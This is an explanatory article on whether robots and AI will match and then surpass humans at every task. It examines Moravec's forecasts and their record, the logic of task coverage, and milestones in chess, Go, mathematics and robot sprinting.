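# Will robots match and then surpass humans at every task, and would the process ever end?

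## What does it mean to say that robots will surpass humans at everything?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and acts on the physical world. Robotics became an engineering discipline in the 1960s and 1970s, and most working robots still do only a few things well, such as welding car bodies or moving boxes in a warehouse. Many roboticists, AI researchers and company heads predict that machines will match people in one kind of work after another, then surpass them in every kind, and then keep improving without end. The prediction covers thinking as well as moving, so "robot" here also includes AI that could do a robot's thinking, even if it has no body yet.

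Leopold Aschenbrenner, a hedge fund manager, sent investors a 167-page letter that forecast superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2028, according to NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa*. On November 28, 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, mocked the fund but agreed that "all human activity will be vastly exceeded by super intelligence and robots". am730's *「AI股神」看淡SpaceX及Tesla 馬斯克反擊借旗下AI爆粗嘲諷* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, quotes his post in English. In the same sentence, Musk warned investors about timing and called the growth curve exponential but wavy. Tesla makes humanoid robots, so Musk has a commercial interest in the forecast.

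### Three claims in one sentence

Forecasts that robots will surpass humans at everything usually combine three claims. The first is that machines will match and then surpass humans at particular tasks. The second is that they will do so at every task, leaving no work that people do better. The third is that this process will never stop.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at long division but has no other skill. Machines could overtake people at everything and then stall slightly above the human level for centuries. Welding robots could keep improving forever while people remain better nurses. Evidence for one claim therefore supports the others only with further argument, and the evidence people usually offer, such as a robot winning a contest, concerns a particular task.

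Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025 that AI will do the things people can do, "not just some of them, but all of them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*.

Claims that robots will surpass humans at everything differ in scope, even when the same person makes them. In a July 2026 interview, The Economist's *Elon Musk’s vision of the future*, Musk expects AI and robots eventually to handle most digital and physical jobs. InfoQuest's *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026), a Thai account of the same interview, includes a broader remark that AI would do almost everything better than people, except being human. In August, Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at digital work by the end of 2027. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital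 At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) explained that this forecast excludes physical labour. The broadest claim with a deadline appears in Robertson's Irish Times column, *If Elon Musk is right and AI makes jobs extinct* (2026), which says that within ten years machines could do every mental or physical job much better than any human.

These forecasts are compatible, but different evidence would refute them. If robots still cannot make a bed in 2028, that would not refute the forecast about digital work. The "most jobs" forecast could come true while people remained the best at thousands of occupations. The version in Robertson's column is also about what machines could do, and people may still be employed in many jobs even if machines could do every job better.

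### What counts as beating people

A task is a piece of work whose result someone can judge. Musk's exception for "being human" fits this definition poorly, because it is hard to say what doing it well would mean. The human advantage at a task is the margin by which people beat machines in quality, speed, reliability or cost. Parity is the point at which a machine does the task as well as a stated human standard, such as a typical person, a professional or a record holder. A machine is superhuman at a task when it beats the best person. Coverage is the share of human tasks at which machines match or beat people. The claim that robots will surpass humans at everything implies at least that coverage will reach 100%.

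Whether a robot has surpassed humans at a task depends largely on which humans it is compared with. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) describes a robot that won all its matches against beginners, 55% of those against intermediate players and none against advanced ones, so "human level" was accurate for the intermediate group. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) presents Ace, a six-axis arm on a sliding stage, designed to meet a higher standard. Its designers built it from scratch because no available industrial robot could accelerate, move and reach well enough to play professionals, whose shots can exceed 20 metres a second and cross the table in under a quarter of a second. Ace plays by the sport's international rules, except that, for safety, nobody may step into the opponent's side of the court and the players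 do not swap ends. Strictly speaking, this could count as a slightly different task.

The choice of measure matters just as much. In May 2026 Figure AI, a company that makes humanoid robots, held a ten-hour parcel-sorting contest between its robots and a man named Aime. Aime won by about 1.5%, sorting 12,924 parcels to the robots' 12,732, according to ForkLog's *Figure AI's robots defeated by human in parcel sorting contest* (2026). But he finished with a sore forearm, while the robots kept sorting. At their contest pace they would sort about 30,500 parcels in 24 hours, more than twice what Aime managed before stopping. A few days earlier, Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, had described four of the company's humanoids sorting almost 50,000 packages in nearly 40 hours with no reported failures.

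Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* relays one critic's objections to the quality of the robots' work. The critic, Howard, saw packages go onto the belt with the barcode facing the wrong way, and one fall off the conveyor. Howard also objected that the robots did only one small part of package sorting. A real logistics centre also needs someone to deal with parcels and situations that do not fit the routine.

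That objection applies beyond parcels, because coverage depends on how one divides work into tasks. Suppose an analyst splits parcel sorting into feeding the belt, checking the labels and handling the exceptions, and machines have reached parity only at feeding. Coverage of the job is then one third. An analyst who treats the job as a single task gets zero from the same facts. Even full coverage depends on the division, since a machine can beat people at a whole job while doing worse at one part of it. A percentage of "human tasks automated" therefore means little without the list of tasks.

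Cost can change whether a robot has the advantage over a person, even if its skill stays the same. Aschenbrenner's fund, which makes its money betting on AI, estimates that a robot can already do an hour of physical work for $22 and that the price will fall to $1 at scale, according to NDTV Profit. If these estimates are right, a robot exactly as good as a person has the advantage where an hour of human labour costs $30 but not where it costs $10. If the robot's price fell to $1, it would have the advantage nearly everywhere.

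### One robot or all machines together

The forecast does not specify whether one machine must do everything. The roboticist Matthew Mason considered this problem in *Should robots be generalists or specialists?* (October 2026), written after a debate on that question at the robotics conference IROS. He imagines a universe of all tasks, where a task is "anything you might ask a robot to do", and each robot is a region in it. A welding robot is a small region, while a general-purpose robot, which does not exist yet, would be a large one, equivalent to a human. Animals have regions too, and the octopus's only partly overlaps the human one. Mason could not think of any skill that people share with ants, unless one ignores scale.

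Machines could come to do everything people do in two ways. A single robot might eventually become able to do every human task, or a great many specialized machines might each handle a few. Mason argued for specialists and concluded that the right mix depends on the application. In a kitchen, for instance, the person is the generalist, and the dishwasher, rice cooker and blender are the specialists.

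The kitchen example also suggests why tiling is harder than it looks. Somebody has to clear the table, load the dishwasher and notice that the rice cooker is still dirty, and none of the specialized appliances does these tasks. Until machines do them too, even a kitchen full of superhuman appliances will need a person.

"Humans" is also ambiguous, because it can mean one person or all people. No one can do everything that people do, so the human region on Mason's map combines the abilities of several billion individuals. The hardest test compares one robot with the best person at each task, and the easiest compares all the world's machines with one typical person. Musk seems to mean all machines against all people, since he refers to "super intelligence and robots", in the plural, and "all human activity". That test is between the other two in difficulty.

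Mason's regions show whether a robot can do a task, but not how well. To express "surpass", we have to give every point two numbers, the best human performance and the best machine performance. The human advantage is the difference between them. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) criticized a different, common model, in which intelligence is a ladder with animals on the lower rungs and AI bound to climb past people. He called it "mythical, like the ladder of evolution". If Kelly is right, nobody can argue that a machine must be better than people at each task because it is cleverer overall. The forecast could still be true, but machines would have to outperform people separately at every point on the map, by whatever measure suits that point. Showing this takes much more evidence than showing that machines have moved one step up a scale.

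### Three ways for a process not to end

The idea of endless improvement is older than Musk's post, in which he mentions exponential growth but doesn't promise that it will last. Moravec (1995), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, predicted that machines would work on an "ever faster, ever smaller scale", but the same sentence finishes with physical nature fully converted into thought, which sounds like an end to the improvement.

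If "unending" means that coverage keeps rising, the process can't be unending on a fixed list of tasks. With 1,000 human tasks, for example, coverage can rise at most 1,000 times before it reaches 100%.

The claim might instead mean that performance at each task keeps rising long after machines have passed people. Improvement can continue without end and still have a limit. Suppose no robot can ever handle a parcel in less than one second, and engineers halve the gap between the current time and that minimum every year. Starting from 2.83 seconds, the time falls to 1.92 after one year and 1.06 after five. It keeps falling forever without reaching one second, but after a decade nobody watching the belt could detect further improvement.

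The process might instead never end because new tasks keep appearing, as writing software and repairing satellites have since 1900. People might then always be better than robots at some tasks, which is close to the opposite of what most people who make the forecast mean.

### Every task in its turn, or every task at once

New tasks also open a gap between two statements that sound alike:

- For every task, there is a date from which machines do it better than people.
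- There is a date from which machines do every task better than people.

The claim that robots will surpass humans at everything can mean two things. The task-by-task statement is that for every task, there is a date from which machines beat people at it. The all-at-once statement is that there is a single date from which machines beat people at every task. If W(x, t) means that machines beat people at task x from date t onwards, the statements are ∀x ∃t W(x, t) and ∃t ∀x W(x, t). The first doesn't imply the second, just as every person having a birthday doesn't imply that everyone has the same birthday.

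Suppose one new task appears each year, starting in year 1, and people are better at each task until machines master it exactly ten years later. Machines then master task 1 in year 11, task 50 in year 60 and task 1,000 in year 1,010. It is true, task by task, that machines eventually surpass people at every one. But people always lead at the tasks that are less than ten years old, so there is never a year in which machines are better at all tasks at once.

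| Year | Tasks in existence | Machines lead | People lead | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 99% |

Coverage in year T is (T − 10)/T, which approaches 100% but never reaches it. Faster growth in the number of tasks leaves more to people. If the number of tasks grows by 2% a year, machines have always mastered exactly the tasks that existed ten years earlier, and coverage stays at 1/1.02¹⁰, or about 82%. If the number doubles every decade, coverage stays at one half. Economists have built models of employment around this race between automation and new tasks. The example doesn't show whether the remaining tasks matter. Ten tasks out of a thousand could be trivial, or they could be how most people earn their living.

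If machines surpass humans at each task by some date, the list of tasks is finite, and machines never lose a lead once they have it, then machines will lead at everything by the latest of those dates. The last two conditions are not safe to assume, because the list may keep growing and machines can lose leads. By the second game of the 2024 table tennis matches, some of the better intermediate players had found weak points in the robot's play that they could exploit.

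The gap also closes if the delay shrinks to nothing. If machines instead need ten years for task 1, nine for task 2, eight for task 3 and so on down to zero, they master tasks 1 to 11 in year 11 and each later task as soon as it appears. People who expect a truly general machine are in effect predicting this. Sutskever's argument that "anything which any one of you can learn, the AI could do as well" applies to each task separately, and it could be true even if AI learned each one ten years later than people did. His forecast that AI will do "all of them", perhaps in three, five or ten years, also requires the delay to vanish. So the disagreement is largely about how quickly machines can learn work that nobody has done before, compared with the people who would otherwise do it, and a robot's record at parcels or table tennis is weak evidence about that.

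## Where does the claim come from, and how did its first timetable fare?

The prediction that machines would overtake humans is much older than robots. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from Samuel Butler, who later became a novelist. Butler compared the "gigantic strides" of machinery with the slow change of animals and plants, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He set no date but called machine supremacy "simply a question of time". The one obstacle he saw was that machines still needed people to reproduce.

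Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, took up the idea in 1951 in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, where he questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine that thinks. He expected thinking machines, once they existed, to surpass people before long and eventually to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, added a deadline to the claim, writing that machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Writers often date this forecast to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960 and quotes the surrounding sentences, in which Simon expected people to keep the jobs where the machines' lead over them was smallest, including some rough manual work and face-to-face services. In another passage from 1960, quoted in *Cognitive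 Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), Simon predicted that computers would duplicate the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but added that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs".

Both of Simon's deadlines passed without the machines he had predicted, although he was right that manual work would be harder to automate than mental work. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had grown wary of such forecasts. In a collection of published predictions about human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University.

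### A landscape under rising water

Moravec knew how badly robots worked, having spent most of the 1970s trying to get one to cross a room. By 1979 it reached its goal three times out of four but took five hours to travel 90 feet, he told Charles Platt for *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile in *Wired*. Programs that only had to reason were doing much better. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec recalled that they worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs of the early 1970s took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table.

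This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox. Reasoning, which people find hard, has been easier for machines than the perception and movement that people find easy. Moravec attributed this to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought that in absolute terms people do it poorly. Arithmetic was his extreme case. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of π after several years of calculating by hand, but they were wrong after the 527th. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits.

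In 1991 Moravec estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) turned these estimates into a picture of human skills as a landscape, where the skills people are better at sit on higher ground. Arithmetic and rote memorization are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. Computing power is a flood that began to cover the lowlands around the middle of the twentieth century and had reached the foothills by 1998. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

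The picture improves on the ladder of intelligence that Kevin Kelly criticized, because it lets machines be far ahead of people at one skill and far behind at another. But it still gives machines a single water level. If skills depend only on computing power, a forecaster who knows the height of each peak and the speed of the flood can predict when machines will match people at each skill, and the last of those dates is when they will have matched people at everything. If skills also depend on something else, such as data or a method nobody has found, the water can stand at different levels in different valleys, and the timetable doesn't follow.

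The heights are also open to dispute. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, considers the evolutionary explanation inadequate as it stands. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers communicate with each other at far higher bandwidth than people do. Epoch AI proposes that a skill will be hard for machines if it is old and if being better at it brought large gains in survival or reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Communication faced little selection until human culture took off, since an animal gains little from being articulate among animals that aren't. General reasoning was valuable but too recent for evolution to have refined it.

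Epoch AI also disputes the idea that evolution could have stored the skills themselves in our genes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, far too few to specify them. Evolution could improve the brain's design and the way it learns, but the details had to come from each person's experience. On this view, a robot builder has to match a very good learning system, not just copy a finished set of reflexes.

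The weak point of the revised explanation is that past selection on a skill is hard to measure, so a theorist could call any skill that robots lack "heavily selected" after the fact. Epoch AI, which calls its picture speculative, proposes variation between people as an independent sign, since people should differ little in skills that were under strong selection. Most adults walk about equally well, but the best mathematicians are many times more productive than typical ones, so machines should master mathematics before plumbing. Epoch AI admits that the sign is imperfect, but theorists can at least use it to make the prediction in advance.

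### From a retina to a whole brain

To say when the flood would reach the peaks, Moravec needed to know how much computing a human brain does. He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it was one of the few pieces of the nervous system whose job robot-vision programs also did. Its circuits detect edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, an article from 1999, gives the steps of the calculation:

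- A million regions at ten detections a second make 10 million detections a second.
- A well-written program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes at least a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
- The retina's processing circuits weigh about 0.02 grams, which gives 50,000 MIPS per gram of nerve tissue.
- A brain weighs about 1,500 grams, and 1,500 × 50,000 is 75 million MIPS. Moravec rounded this up to 100 million, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

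In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) repeated the estimate with "a few hundred" instructions per detection. With 300 instructions, the same steps would give 225 million MIPS. He called the whole procedure "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

The riskiest step in Moravec's estimate is extrapolating from the retina to the rest of the brain. Anders Sandberg objected to it in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), arguing that the retina is thin, regular and highly optimized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. His rough count of signals between groups of cortical cells came to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the error could go either way. Because vision is so important, the retina may do an unusual amount of computation for its size, which would make his figure for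 the brain too high. But the retina also has to be thin enough for light to pass through, and tissue without that constraint might compute more per gram, which would make his figure too low.

Moravec's own estimate of the brain's computing power had already risen a hundredfold. In the 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and computers and got 1 trillion operations a second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion. When he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, he got 100 trillion.

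Moravec thought that chess supported the last figure. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But only the match result determines that fraction. If the brain estimate had been ten times larger, Moravec could have supposed that Kasparov used one part in 300, and the match would have fitted just as well.

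Even a correct figure would give only the computing power needed to run an efficient program that does the brain's work. Such programs existed for detecting edges, but nobody had one for folding a towel or reassuring a patient.

### Lizards, mice, monkeys and people

Moravec placed four generations of "universal robots" between the robots of the 1990s and a machine with human abilities. They would do many jobs by running different programs, as a personal computer does. In 1991 he illustrated them with a robot that makes beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. The lizard-like robot follows a fixed list of steps, so if it bangs its elbow while chopping, it will do so again the next time. The mouse-like robot has several ways to do each step. A collision counts as "pain" and lowers the weight of the choice that led to it, so the robot gradually switches to chopping with its other hand. The monkey-like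 robot first cooks the meal many times in a simulation, so its elbow hits the cabinet only there. The human-like robot combines such a simulator with a reasoning program, which lets it generalize.

Moravec published dates for these robots several times. In 2003 he gave most of the dates as "within" a number of years, so the table's last column counts forward from that year.

| Robot | Computing power (2003 article) | Date given in 1991 | Date given in 1995 | Date given in 2003 |
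|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | 10,000 MIPS | 2000–2010 | about 2010 | about 2020 |
| Mouse-like | 300,000 MIPS | 2010–2020 | 2020 | about 2033 |
| Monkey-like | 10 million MIPS | 2020–2030 | 2030 | about 2043 |
| Human-like | 300 million MIPS | 2030–2040 | about 2040 | about 2053 |

He had two arguments for the pace. The first was that the price of computing was falling steadily. In 2003 he reckoned that the amount of computing a given sum could buy had doubled each year during the 1990s, and that another 20 or 30 years at that rate would close the gap with the brain. The second compared engineering with evolution. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and animals with brains like a guppy's perhaps 200 million years later. Robots had made the same progress in about 20 years, so the remaining 350 million years of evolution should take about 35.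 This second argument assumes that a longer stretch of evolution means a harder engineering problem, so it is open to Epoch AI's objection to the paradox, that age alone may be a poor guide to difficulty.

Moravec expected the market to turn computers into robots. Factories already had driverless carts, but most followed wires under the floor, and customers rejected robots that moved more freely but got stuck in corners or fell down stairs after a month of working well. He thought customers would keep a robot only if it worked for six months without a serious mistake. Carts and floor cleaners that met this standard would earn money to develop better ones. Small robot vacuum cleaners for homes would come next, then cleaners with arms for dusting and picking things up, and then larger machines able to do many jobs. Each sale would pay for improvements that led to more sales, in what he called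 "a mutually reinforcing spiral". Moravec acted on this plan in February 2003 by co-founding Seegrid, which set out to sell a cart that customers would train by pushing it once through their building.

Moravec claimed that the spiral would lead to machines surpassing people at everything. He told Platt in 1995 that robots would be at least as good as people at every job by about 2040. This version of the claim sets a single date for every job. In 1999 he went beyond jobs, writing that human-like robots would "outperform us in any conceivable area of endeavor, intellectual or physical".

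### How the dates turned out

Moravec's hardware forecast has done well. In 1998 he expected home computers to reach the 100 million MIPS of a human brain before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, which it describes as similar to the raw processing power of a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The low end of that range equals Moravec's figure. An H100 is a data-centre chip and costs far more than the $1,000 he had in mind for a robot's brain, but that part of the forecast has until about 2030 to come true.

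The units don't match perfectly, since AI chips reach such speeds only on arithmetic they can do in parallel. Moravec made a similar distinction about Deep Blue, which was equivalent to a 3 million MIPS machine at chess but only a 1,000 MIPS machine at general computing. The difference matters less for modern AI chips, because the neural networks they run can do a wide range of tasks.

The forecast about chores failed. Moravec wrote in 2003 that perhaps by 2020 there would be robots "the size of people" that owners could program for "almost any simple chore". In 1999 he had given the same robots a date of 2010. He had in mind vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage, and later tidying up, fetching things and mowing lawns. Humanoid robots do exist in 2026, and those in Figure AI's contest nearly matched a man at sorting parcels. But that is one chore, and in October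 2026 the roboticist Matthew Mason could still write that no general-purpose robot exists. The early part of the spiral did happen, and vacuum cleaners that map a home and recharge themselves at a dock are now ordinary products. They did not gain arms and develop into universal robots on anything like his schedule.

Lack of computing power can't explain the failure. A chip that runs at 100 million MIPS has 10,000 times the power that Moravec allotted to the lizard-like robot. Even if he underestimated the computing that nerve tissue does by a factor of a hundred, as Sandberg's count implies, the robot would need 1 million MIPS, and the chip would still have a hundred times that.

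Abilities also arrived in a different order than Moravec predicted. He put social interaction on a peak beside hand-eye coordination, and he expected robots to perceive and move like animals before they could reason about the everyday world. Instead, chatbots that converse fluently arrived before robots that could do the housework. Epoch AI's version of the paradox explains this better than the landscape does, because language evolved recently and people have left an enormous written record for machines to learn from.

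Moravec's date for human-level machines has not arrived yet, but its history gives some reason for doubt. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he wrote that in 1974 he thought the necessary computing power was about ten years away. By the end of the decade he thought it was about 20 years away, and in the mid-1980s he moved the date to 2020 or 2030. The first estimate assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme and the second assumed the kind of spending that weapons laboratories received, but neither happened. From the mid-1980s on he relied on ordinary price trends, and his hardware dates became much more stable, while his dates for robots kept slipping.

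### Was computing power the bottleneck?

Moravec had a good reason to think so. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers, short of money and sharing out ever cheaper machines, went on working with about 1 MIPS each, and robots hardly improved. After 1990 the power available to a typical project doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and things that had been hopeless began to work. In October 1995 an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States, steering itself for more than 95% of the way with a laptop of about 25 MIPS.

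Hanson questioned this evidence in March 1998. The fields in which Moravec saw progress keep pace with hardware were chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing power was the limit there, and had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much their programs knew. If they were right, faster computers would explain progress in the fields they avoided, but that progress would be weak evidence about the fields they chose. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to build intelligence from conscious thought alone, when most of it was unconscious and needed both vast computing power and vast accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether gathering that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware.

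Moravec conceded that if someone handed a few researchers an enormous computer overnight, other bottlenecks would appear, but he argued that in the conditions of 1998 computing power set the pace. Hanson had also asked why, on that theory, funders shouldn't dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. To answer, Moravec sketched a model in which the cost of computing halves every year. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get machines powerful enough for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers, each with a $10 million supercomputer, have enough power by year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, because many contributions depend on luck, which requires many attempts.

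That answer brings in trials, which the flood leaves out. If progress needs trials as well as computing power, a forecast has to include how many trials the job takes and how fast people can make them, as Hanson pointed out. Moravec guessed that the trials would come from a robot industry larger than the information industry, in which the hard parts of dealing with the physical world would be "front and center". His timetable therefore depended on the spiral to supply the experience that faster chips could not. When the spiral stalled at vacuum cleaners, the trials did not come at the rate he needed.

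Epoch AI attributes performance to computing power, data and algorithms. By its estimates, a person's brain does between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in about 30 years of life, and the leading AI systems use at least as much computation in training and far more data. People are still better at many tasks, so Epoch AI concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for them. This inference depends on the same kind of uncertain brain estimate that Moravec used. But it fits the record of the lizard-like robot, where even a large error in the estimate would not close the gap.

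Moravec wrote in 1999 that if his assumption was wrong, there would someday be animal or human skills that robots could not master "even after they have enough computer power to match the whole brain". By his own measure, computers now have that power, and robots in 2026 still can't master handling unfamiliar objects in an ordinary home. He thought such a failure would lead scientists to look for some fundamental ability that brains have and computers lack. Epoch AI offers a less drastic explanation. The brain may learn physical skills from less experience than today's machines need, and engineers could close that gap with better algorithms, more robot data or both. Moravec based his dates on the falling price of computing, but that trend can't be used to predict how long closing the gap will take.

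## How does a machine overtake people at a single task?

Machines have overtaken people at many tasks, usually in similar stages. At first the machine does worse than a human beginner, then it improves until it beats the best person. For some time after that, a person and a machine working together may do better than the machine alone, because the person can still catch some of its mistakes, but eventually the person adds nothing.

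These stages vary enormously in length. Computers took about half a century to pass through the human range at chess, while robots took at most four years at sprinting.

### Chess and Go

Chess has the best long-term record because its players are rated on a common scale, called Elo. A player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for each one the weaker player scores. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest rating any person had reached by 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

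AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI develops, used this scale to date the stages in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). It put the first complete chess program, which appeared around 1957, at about beginner level, although the evidence for that rating is thin. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but a single match doesn't prove that the machine was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore dates the overtaking to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. Chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman.

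The engines kept improving afterwards. By 2020 the best was rated 3558, and the Elo formula implies that Carlsen at his peak would have scored about two points in a hundred games against it. This is approximate because engines and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents.

In "centaur" chess, a person played with the help of several engines and mainly chose between them when they disagreed. The economics blog post *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) reports that some players thought people no longer helped at 90 minutes a game but still did at one day a move. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), engines had for years been so strong that having a person choose between them made no sense, and a program now did it instead. In principle, the team can always match the engine by copying its moves, so the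 person helps only by knowing when to overrule it. People lost that ability sooner in faster games.

Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beating the best human player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968 and estimates that programs had passed beginner level by 1987. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. That October, DeepMind revealed a version that had trained only by playing against itself and had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke Jie.

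Go programs improved far faster in the last stage of overtaking humans than they had before. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that they went from never having beaten a professional to dominating the world champion in about six months. This would have looked like a sudden leap to anyone who had watched only the professional games, because the decades of steady gains before it showed up in the amateur ratings.

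Hardware explains much of the slow pace in chess. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reports that each doubling of hardware adds only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, there were about 33 doublings between 1957 and 2006. Those would account for 1,000 to 2,000 of the roughly 2,100 points that the machines gained, and better programs and bigger budgets would account for the rest.

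### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have no Elo scale for research, so the stages are harder to date, but AI seems to have moved through the upper part of the range very quickly. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is a claim about where the zeros of a certain function lie, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

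The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the proof and a shorter version of 76,000 lines (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

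Alpöge and Claude worked together, but Alpöge's share of the work shrank along the way. He guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." In chess, people's contribution faded over a decade or more, whereas here much of it faded within a single project.

Whether Claude is superhuman at mathematics depends on which parts of the subject one considers. It clearly is at proving this theorem, since nobody else had managed it. But mathematicians also choose which questions to work on and invent the concepts that make them answerable. Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether a theorem was worth proving, so there is no comparable test of whether machines do those parts better than people.

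### Running

Running is the clearest case of robots overtaking people at a physical task. The winner of Beijing's half marathon for humanoid robots took 2 hours 40 minutes in April 2025. A year later Lightning, a robot from the phone maker Honor, ran the race in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds.

Robot sprinting improved just as fast. In May 2022 Cassie, a two-legged robot at Oregon State University, ran 100 metres in 24.37 seconds, a Guinness record for robots (Crowley, Dao and colleagues, *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running*, 2025). The winner at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025 took 21.50 seconds, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Los robots Tiangong bajan de los nueve segundos en los 100 metros* (2026). At the second Games, in August 2026, Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid from the Beijing company X-Humanoid,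 won in 8.64 seconds. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) gives the best 2025 time as "over 12 seconds", which conflicts with OhMyGeek!'s figure, but either one implies a large improvement in one year.

Tiangong robots also set the best robot times over 400 and 1,500 metres.

| Distance | Best robot time, 2026 | Human record | Robot's average speed | Human's average speed |
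|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 11.6 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 10.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 2:21.64 | 3:26 | 10.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s |
| Half marathon | 50:26 | 57:20 | 7.0 m/s | 6.1 m/s |

The robot's lead is widest at 1,500 metres, where it averaged a higher speed than Usain Bolt did over 100 metres. People run longer races more slowly because they tire. Motors don't tire in this way, but they can overheat, and a robot has to carry enough energy for the distance.

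### How the robots got so fast

Robots have become faster sprinters partly because engineers improved their bodies. Rediff, an Indian news site, reports that X-Humanoid made Tiangong's torso and waist lighter, improved its motors and let its joints move further. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports that Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres, to 1.05 metres. Tiangong also appears to take more than 50 steps over 100 metres, compared with Bolt's 41, which works out to at least 5.3 steps a second to his 4.3. Short steps suit its motors and may help it balance.

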